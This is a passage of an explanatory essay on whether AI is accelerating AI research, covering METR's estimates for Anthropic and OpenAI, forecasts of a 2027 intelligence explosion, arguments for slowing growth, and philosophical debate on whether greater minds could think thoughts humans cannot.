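Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the staff figure of 12 is consistent with a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the figure at roughly two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. The growth rates in Genewein and colleagues' report give 2.7 to 3.2 times for an exact doubling.

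Labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms. If compute for experiments matters as much as labour, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster research uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that labour has to increase perhaps tenfold, but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

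The match with the polls is interesting, but both numbers are too uncertain for it to confirm either one. On the same assumptions, the 2.8-fold gain from code alone would multiply the overall pace by only 1.3 to 1.4, which is at the bottom of METR's range, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. The code figure is for the spring and the polls are for October, so both could be roughly right if AI's contribution grew quickly in between.

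By Cotra's reasoning, the next step would be much harder. For progress to run at four times the old rate with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve six to eight times as fast as they once did. Labour would then have to rise by a factor of roughly 40 to 60, and by more once ideas get harder to find. How long that would take depends on how fast AI labour grows. Productivity, as reported by staff, doubled within months, and at that rate a fivefold increase would take about a year.

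### Whether the autumn findings conflict

Anthropic's own statements in August and September sounded more cautious than METR's in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company's public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, however, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

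In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on a model's testing published with its release. Its figure in the card for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. Thezvi attributes METR's higher figure of 1.9 to the inclusion of newer internal models. These estimates do not conflict, because a minimum of 1.5 is compatible with a central estimate of 1.9, and METR's interval contains all three figures.

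The disagreement is about whether Anthropic has reached a threshold it set for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might imminently reach this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

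Whether progress has doubled could depend on the choice of baseline. Infobae reports that METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025, which includes its baseline period, may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was faster, progress has not yet doubled by Anthropic's definition. One year is also a short time for judging whether a new rate is sustained. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

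Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also acknowledged the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which software can grade, and might not extend to messier work. This matters for the feedback argument because choosing what to research is messy work. As McCandlish summarized it, METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

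### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Critics of the feedback view mostly accept that AI helps to improve AI, but they doubt that it helps enough to keep growth accelerating. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), who argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Such growth requires r to stay above its critical value through repeated doublings, even as the easy improvements run out, so a few fast doublings would not show that it will last.

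In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, and that AI developers may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. Cotra also starts from the premise that ideas get harder to find, but concludes that AI's contribution must already be very large, because progress sped up anyway.

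In the simple model of a weak loop, a strength of 1 means that the loop just sustains itself. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which would multiply the pace by 1.1 to 1.25. The low end of METR's range is an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, with 80% of the increase due to AI. AI alone would then multiply the pace by 1.24, which is within Naam's range, so Naam could still be right. METR's central estimate implies that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which would take a strength of about 0.4. That is well above Naam's estimate but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs.

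This comparison assumes a steady state, and Anthropic was far from one. A company that hands a large part of its research to AI within a year gets a sudden increase in research effort. Some of the speed-up could therefore be temporary, in which case the underlying loop is weaker than 0.4. But the loop could also get stronger as AI takes over more kinds of research, so a 2026 measurement doesn't set a limit for later years. Naam wrote before METR published its findings, and he allowed that better data could change the conclusion.

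Computing power is the most concrete obstacle. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that a team can write code and prepare experiments in hours instead of days but still needs cluster time, electricity and clean data to test its ideas. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, doing everything else ten times faster would make the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Even if everything else were instant, the project would be at most twice as fast.

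Cotra's formula has no such ceiling, because it lets extra thought partly make up for scarce compute. Researchers might, for example, choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. If algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, the part of the work that AI can't shorten is at most a third to a half. Thezvi notes that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in its conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

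### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

METR's estimate immediately influenced the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

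The group forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The most bullish member had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

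| Method | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
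| Apply a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement on 2027 is less convincing than it would be from six independent forecasts, because several methods rely on the same year of data from one company, including staff polls that METR considers very weak evidence. Davidson's model also assumes that the loop can sustain itself, which is disputed. The straight-line forecast of research taste is more informative about the near term because it doesn't depend on further acceleration. If it is right, AI could match the best human researchers in 2027 even without hyperbolic growth.

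The February date comes from a model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure but reached no strong conclusions. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure makes the model fit the present without correcting whatever made it wrong, and it treats an uncertain figure as known. When the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. If the true speed-up in October was at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution had hardly grown since May, and much of the reason for moving the forecast to 2027 disappears.

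## The view that growth is levelling off

The METR data behind the exponential view also fit a curve that flattens. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth had been slowing for eight months when the paper was published.

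They don't claim to have proved this. They say that continued exponential growth is also plausible, and that they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are. Their version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a blunter subtitle but states the same aim.

Two other arguments for a slowdown don't depend on the choice of curve. Each gain in ability may need more computing power than the last, and gains on tests may not carry over to real work.

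### Fitting an S-curve to METR's data

METR and Ge and colleagues reached opposite conclusions partly because METR minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon itself. By the latter measure, the S-curve has a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential has one of 340. These figures must be in squared minutes, because the leading models of 2025 had horizons of two or three hours, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

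Judging fit by squared errors in minutes favours the curve that passes closest to the latest models. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of 2, and o3 at 121 minutes instead of 110. The GPT-2 figure is wrong by a factor of ten and the o3 figure by only 10%, yet the o3 error counts more than a thousand times as much. With squared errors in the logarithm of the time, the GPT-2 error counts nearly 600 times as much as the o3 error.

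Logarithms suit these data better, because the uncertainty in METR's estimates grows in proportion to the horizon. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 both run from about half the estimate to about double. Squared errors in minutes therefore give most of the weight to the measurements with the widest intervals. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fair to compare curves fitted in different ways, and that they judged each curve on the same models they had fitted it to. Their S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has only two.

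They also offer a reason to expect flattening. In a second model, ability is the product of two parts, each following its own S-curve. Base ability comes mostly from model size and training data, and reasoning ability comes from training a model to write out intermediate steps. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning ability was due to pass its own in June 2026. Gains in reasoning took over just as growth in base ability slowed, so overall ability looked like one long exponential.

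Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the general case, the product of several equally steep S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows exponentially, so the product does too, at the sum of their rates. Each factor largely stops contributing to growth after its own inflection point. With three factors, the product grows about 20-fold per unit of time at first, then about 7-fold, then about 2.7-fold. By the last inflection point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple after that.

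Airspeed records followed a similar course. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits and a better engine replaced them. The record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody has had a strong enough reason to develop the next kind of engine.

The theorem doesn't quite match METR's data, however, because the theorem's growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling time became shorter after 2023. The fitted model avoids this problem by letting reasoning contribute only in models trained for it, so a new technology can speed up growth before its contribution saturates. But the next new technology could then speed up growth again.

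Later models soon exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve. The curve reached its inflection point in mid-2025, when METR put the best models' time horizon at about two hours. The ceiling is twice that, or about four hours, and perhaps five on METR's enlarged set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier. He also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even so, the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which is still above the ceiling, and no single correction by METR lowers the estimate below 7.

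METR's long-run exponential was also much too low. Starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached only about five hours by then. Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence against both curves, because neither included the speed-up in growth.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when the horizon would be at most eight hours, and only then flattens. The reasoning part could roughly double from its inflection point, which would put the ceiling near 16 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that METR's updated tests put recent models far above that. According to the report, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling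 roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is second-hand and comes from a new set of tasks, but if it is even half right, horizons did not level off when predicted.

These results count against the dates and ceilings that Ge and colleagues fitted. They don't refute the broader claim that growth will flatten unless developers keep finding new methods, because its supporters can add an S-curve for each new method. Ge and colleagues accept that their data cannot show whether another breakthrough as productive as reasoning is coming.

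### What each gain costs

Growth could also slow because of diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a scaling law for language models. If L is the loss, meaning a model's average prediction error, and C is the compute used in training, then:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Each further factor of ten cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05), or 2^20). The last column of the table assumes that training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has for the largest models.

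| Training compute | Loss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none |
| 10 | 89% | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 79% | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 71% | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 10 years |

Toby Ord has argued from this law that progress through scaling requires far more resources than smooth charts suggest. Developers have to multiply their resources for each improvement of the same size, so the trend can last only as long as they can keep doing that.

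Ord makes a similar argument about inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. Developers usually plot a reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the computing it uses per question. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference with every question. An ability that costs an enormous amount per question may therefore have little practical effect.

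One reply is that a small fall in loss can make a model much more useful. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct piece of text, and most pieces are easy to predict. If the average loss on a 100-piece passage falls by 0.1, the probability of that passage rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small rise in a test score can also reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Ge and colleagues themselves cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who found that small gains in accuracy per step compound over long tasks.

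The figure of a million also depends on the formula. No one can predict every next word, so some loss will always remain, but the 2020 law has no floor to represent this. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a law with a floor. The part of the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of roughly 0.15, so halving that part takes about a hundred times the compute.

METR's time horizons have risen with compute far more steeply than loss has fallen. If failures per step had fallen only as fast as loss does in the 2020 scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute would have made horizons 12% longer. Since 2019, a tenfold increase has come with horizons 3.6 times as long.

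At that exchange rate, tighter budgets would slow growth without stopping it. With flat spending and effective compute growing only 4.5-fold a year, horizons would still grow about 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months instead of every six and a half. Growth would level off only if effective compute stopped growing exponentially or the exchange rate got worse.

Some evidence from 2025 suggested that scaling up training might be bringing smaller gains. ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, along with a large expansion of reinforcement learning, had brought no very large jumps in capability. Progress was still somewhat faster than before, and the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days that year.

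The recent speed-up may also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. While that share is small, a developer can increase it much faster than the total compute budget. Raising it from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning fifty times as much compute without a larger budget, but after that the share can at most double.

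Growth in computing power had a similar one-time advantage. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's supply of AI computing had grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because a huge chip industry already existed and could switch to AI. According to the essay, some of these advantages will probably run out eventually.

By the autumn of 2026, the slowdown had not shown up in broad test scores. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The two indexes combine different benchmarks, so the difference between the rates may not be meaningful, but neither rate suggests a plateau. METR's partly redacted review of Anthropic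 also found no strong diminishing returns, according to thezvi.

Recent spending gives more support to Ord's point about inference. The September post in OpenAI's series *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used a little over $600 of agent computing a day, at list prices, in mid-August 2026. The November post reports that the figure had reached $2,400 by October. Much of the increase probably comes from researchers running more agents at once, so it doesn't show that each task costs more. The researchers also seem to think the agents are worth the money. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

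### Horizons on real work

AI could also keep improving exponentially on tests while improving much more slowly at real work. In November 2026, Naam compared test-based horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He took the test-based horizons from estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's, which he based on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

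The gap is even wider against the best AI available on September 1, which has a converted estimate of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. From March to October, the estimated share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. METR's logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, so each month's two rates are enough to fit it if each band is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

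| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizons are uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks used in the fit, but the October one is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The growth rates are more surprising, because the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's own trends, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This agrees with Naam's other main finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than test-based forecasts predicted.

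The reason may be that the kind of work matters more than its length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. When tasks of equal length differ this much in difficulty, making them longer changes the average success rate only slightly, so the fitted curve is shallow and reaches 80% only for very short tasks.

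*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, objects to METR's chart on similar grounds. A 50% success rate is a low bar, and there are no data on how horizons grow at 95% or 99%, the rates that matter for work that nobody checks.

### Whether the two kinds of horizon are comparable

Naam's multiples compare quantities that METR and the companies measured in different ways. METR timed people on most of its tasks. OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

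The largest distortion could arise if OpenAI estimated times for its own researchers, who know the code. METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, 12 minutes for an OpenAI researcher would be one to three and a half hours for a newcomer, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold.

In an addendum, Naam addresses the objection that real requests may also include some that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This would shorten the 80% horizon drastically and the 50% horizon much less.

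Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may account for part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Success rates could rise without better models if researchers learn which tasks agents do well, or could understate progress if researchers give better models harder tasks.

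Human help biases the comparison in the opposite direction, at least in OpenAI's earlier data. In the six months before its September post, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. METR's agents work without human help, so an internal horizon that counted those tasks as successes would be too long.

The test-based figure of 26.7 hours is also uncertain, because it was converted from another index. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, its 80% horizon should be four to six times shorter, or roughly 7 to 10 hours. That is still about 35 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, but far less than 133 times.

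Some of the gap is surely real. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences METR itself lists between its tasks and ordinary work. A computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few limit resources or penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. METR's November results on judgement support part of this criticism.

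But this criticism is mainly about how long the horizons are, not whether their growth is slowing. In METR's original data, models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. A fixed 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every five months, horizons on real work would reach today's test results in about two years. Growth on real work would be slower only if the gap kept widening, and Naam's evidence for that covers four months at one company and one success rate.

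Agents that can complete only short tasks with 80% reliability can still be very useful to people who check their work. In an OpenAI poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-level human engineer and a model from 2024.

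## The view that greater minds would think what we cannot

METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so even a time horizon of a thousand years would refer to work that people could do if they lived long enough. The claim that machines could have thoughts that humans cannot needs a different kind of argument, and the usual one starts with a comparison between humans and other animals.

A dog can learn its name, the way home and its owner's moods, but it will never grasp what a prime number is. The linguist Noam Chomsky makes the same point with rats. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), because it has no concepts from which to build the rule. Humans evolved too, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the one brain that could understand everything. So some truths are probably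 beyond our understanding, and a different kind of mind might grasp them.

Most people would agree that human minds have limits. Anyone who uses the analogy also has to show that our limits are like the dog's, which no amount of teaching, time or equipment would remove.

### Prediction, talent and closure

Vinge's version is about prediction. Early in his career he offered the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a person with superhuman intelligence, and Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as clever as the character to work out exactly what the character would do. Vinge extended this to history, arguing that human forecasts won't be worth much once greater minds make the important decisions. This limits what we can foresee, not what we can understand, and it limits foresight only partly, since a chess beginner playing a grandmaster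 can't predict her moves but can confidently predict that she will win.

Bostrom bases his case for quality superintelligence, as distinct from the speed and collective forms, on talents that some minds lack. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, yet these animals have nothing like human language. Some people with normal intelligence have congenital amusia and can't recognise a simple tune. Bostrom concludes that such talents depend on specialised circuitry as well as general brainpower. If some people lack a circuit that most people have, there may also be useful circuits that every human lacks. A machine with one of these circuits might have as large an advantage over us as language gave us over other animals, even if it had no more computing power than a human brain.

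This is a good argument that minds could be far more capable than ours, but someone can lack a talent without lacking the concepts it involves. A person with amusia can read a score, study acoustics and know what a tune is. Bostrom claims only that a quality superintelligence could do what humans in practice cannot, and that could be true even if we could understand everything it did.

Chomsky goes further and divides questions into problems and mysteries. The human mind has the right kind of concepts for tackling problems, however hard they are, but mysteries are outside its range. He argues that any mind with real abilities must have such limits, because the same inborn structure produces both. The genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Likewise, the inborn structure that lets people reach good scientific theories from little evidence must also steer them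 away from other theories, some of which may be true. This argument gives a reason to expect mysteries but no way to identify one, because a question that has gone unanswered for centuries could still be a problem.

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave this idea, cognitive closure, its standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. A property closed to a rat may therefore be open to a monkey, and a property is no less real because some mind can't grasp it.

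McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Introspection acquaints us with consciousness and perception acquaints us with the brain, as an object in space, but neither acquaints us with both. McGinn thinks we can't infer the property from what we perceive either, because such inferences only produce more physical concepts.

That last step is the weakest. Physicists also started from perception, and they arrived at quantum fields and curved spacetime, which resemble nothing anyone has seen. McGinn can reply that these are still physical concepts and that explaining consciousness requires a different kind of concept. But then the argument depends on a view about consciousness in particular and gives little support to the idea that human thought has gaps everywhere.

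### Whether human mathematics is narrow

A more general argument would have to rest on limits in human thought itself. Wolpert, who works on physics and computation at the Santa Fe Institute, tries to make one in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He first argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should have given our ancestors little more ability than social omnivores needed on the African savanna. If a complete science requires abilities that were useless there, we shouldn't expect to have them.

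But particle physics was also useless on the savanna, and humans still developed it. Wolpert suggests that tools made this possible. Writing and other aids extended our minds, and extended minds made better aids, until we could think well beyond what survival required. He suspects, though, that this process only enlarged the abilities we started with and may never add a new kind.

He also offers a statistical argument based on Laplace's law of succession. Under this law, if all n cases observed so far share a feature, the chance that the next case shares it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). None of the billions of other species that have existed could fully understand physical reality, since each would have failed to grasp things human science already contains. With n at one billion, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

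Wolpert calls this calculation crude, and it has a serious flaw. It treats humans as a species drawn at random, but the test that the other species fail comes from our own science. The same calculation would put the odds against humans having algebra at a billion to one, because no other species has it.

Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of human mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set ("1 + 1 = 2" has five), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form. Some writers think people were lucky to evolve a language that can express the laws of nature, and Wolpert compares them to an ant congratulating itself that the rules of the universe can all be written in pheromone trails. Perhaps mathematics seems to describe reality so well only because we notice the parts of reality that it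 can describe.

As an example of what humans might be unable to think, Wolpert imagines proofs with a continuous range of steps instead of a first, second and third, where each step is itself a continuum of symbols. Such a proof would be more like a curve drawn across a plane than a text. We can describe it in a finite sentence, but he argues that this only refers to the idea and doesn't let us reason in that way.

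Language and mathematics may share a form for a less worrying reason. People have to store proofs, check them and pass them on, and separate symbols survive copying better than continuous ones. Wolfram makes a similar point about thoughts in general in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*. Activity differs from brain to brain and changes constantly, so a thought can last or spread only if the brain packages it into robust, discrete units such as words. If that is right, any community of thinkers would settle on finite strings, and we can learn little about our particular limits from the fact that humans use them.

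### More neurons, or a different design

Wolfram, a physicist who designed the programming language named after him, also considers what would happen if brains simply got larger. He estimates that a cat's brain has about 100 million neurons and a human's about 100 billion. Sentences built from smaller phrases seem possible with a brain the size of a human's but not a cat's, and he asks what 100 trillion neurons would make possible.

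Wolfram's answer depends on an idea he calls computational irreducibility. For many systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. But every such system also has regularities that allow shortcuts, and brains rely on these. A concept such as "rock" is a shortcut, and so is a law of physics. A bigger brain could hold more of them. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can contain millions of internal patterns that he is willing to call emergent concepts, most of which have no name.

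Language may be able to express a concept that has no name, since a long description may replace the missing word. Wolfram himself expects that a bigger brain could give us at least a rough version of what it was thinking. But we might miss whole layers of abstraction, like a dog that hears a philosophical discussion and picks out only an occasional "sit".

He is also unsure that higher abstractions involve a new kind of thinking. His programming language includes functions that operate on other functions, and users typically need months or years with specific cases before they are comfortable with the general idea. Once people understand such abstractions, however, most don't feel structurally different from what they knew before. Several that once seemed obscure have become familiar through education, without bigger brains.

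Wolfram suggests that a really different mind would come from a different design rather than a larger size. A brain turns a large amount of sensory data into a single stream of decisions, and we experience a single thread of thought. A "multiway" mind would have several threads that branch and merge, which adding neurons to a human brain would not produce.

### What could produce another threshold

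If there is a threshold above us, a mind would need some advantage over ours to cross it. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, including memory, exact copying and the direct sharing of experience, all of which grow with computing power. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives a longer list of advantages that minds in general might have over human ones. Both lists also include speed, but speed alone would not give Vinge's dog a human insight.

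The table compares the main candidates against the three senses in which a thought could be unimaginable: as an experience we can't have, a structure too large to hold in mind, or a concept that no human language could express.

| Candidate | What it might allow | Sense of "unimaginable" |
|---|---|---|
| Far larger working memory | seeing every step of a huge proof at once | too large |
| Exact copying and merging of experience | remembering first-hand what a thousand copies did on the same afternoon | experience, and too large |
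| Inspecting and rewriting one's own thinking | watching a concept form and changing how it forms | experience, and possibly inexpressible |
| New built-in senses | perceiving computer code as directly as we see a face | experience |
| New built-in concepts | sorting the world in a way that no human could learn | inexpressible, by definition |

Working memory is the simplest case. Wolfram estimates that adults can keep about five to seven items in mind at once, which limits how deeply we can nest one phrase inside another. It may also limit which connections we notice. Wolfram expects bigger brains to find "grand analogies" between distant fields that no single person knows well enough to compare. But people might be able to learn such an analogy piece by piece once it has been found.

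More capacity might even remove a reason to form concepts. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that humans develop deep models and abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can transmit everything may not need to summarise, so it might never learn such abstractions, or might learn very different ones. Current models do seem to have learned at least some human abstractions from training on human data.

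Copying and merging would change more about what it is like to be a mind. Digital systems can copy their memories exactly, and identical systems can pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that each makes during training. Yudkowsky thinks that advanced AIs might share thoughts and skills in their stored form, without translating them into language. He also thinks that the sharp line between a group and an individual may be peculiar to humans. No person knows what that would be like, but we can describe it and study its effects. Computers have had large memories and exact copying for decades, so if either were enough on its own to cross a threshold, some machine should have crossed it already.

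Yudkowsky imagines a new sense for computer code. He compares programmers to blind painters who also lack a visual cortex and work one pixel at a time with no picture of the whole. An AI with a built-in sense for code might program better than humans without being more intelligent in general. But people can already state anything a program contains, so the sense would give the AI an experience and a large practical advantage, and not a truth that humans couldn't express. It would matter more if McGinn is right that our concepts can extend only a limited distance beyond what we perceive, because a new sense could then bring new concepts.

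The ability to rewrite one's own thinking is the most plausible way past closure. McGinn defines closure by a mind's procedures for forming concepts, and a mind that could change those procedures could become a different type of mind. Humans can think about their own thoughts but can't observe or edit the process that forms a concept. Even a mind that could edit this process could not deliberately aim at a concept it had no idea of, so it would have to try changes partly blindly and keep whatever worked. Evolution presumably got from dog-like minds to ours in much the same way, over a very long time. A machine could test changes far faster, if it could tell which were improvements.

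### Whether asking the question is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails because humans can understand the questions that baffle them. A monkey doesn't understand electrons and can't ask about them either, whereas we can ask how brains produce consciousness and understand the question. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett added that people can in principle understand any grammatical sentence of their language, so they should also be able to understand the series of sentences that best states the solution to such a question.

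The argument from language assumes that the solution can be put into sentences of a human language, which defenders of closure deny. A reader may also understand every sentence of a book without grasping the whole. The broader claims that human thought is universal, and that we could never recognise a completely untranslatable way of thinking, would help Dennett, but they need separate arguments.

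McGinn's position includes a reply to the point about questions. The concepts needed to state a problem may differ from those needed to solve it. Our concepts of the brain and of consciousness are enough to ask how the two are connected, but we may still be unable to form the concept that would explain the connection.

The history of mathematics supports McGinn's point that people can understand a question without having the concepts to answer it. The ancient Greeks understood the question of how to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a straightedge and compass, but it stayed open for two thousand years. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists, using algebra that the Greeks didn't have. People did eventually develop the concepts they needed, as Dennett would expect. Such successes are evidence that our concepts can grow a long way, but the evidence is biased,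 because any question that is truly closed to us would still be unsolved and so wouldn't be counted among them.

Being able to pose every question of a certain kind doesn't guarantee being able to answer them all. A short program can list every question of the form "Does this program ever stop?", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer all of them correctly. This limit is on methods rather than concepts, since we understand what it would mean for any of these programs to stop.

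Dennett's objection therefore weakens McGinn's example without refuting it, and it barely applies to Wolpert, who is more interested in questions that we can't ask. Wolpert distinguishes what we cannot know from what we cannot conceive. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but we can easily conceive of the number. A single-celled paramecium lacks even the idea of a question. Wolpert wonders whether we similarly lack other ideas that are just as basic and just as necessary for understanding reality. If we do, we wouldn't feel baffled, just as a dog isn't baffled by prime numbers.

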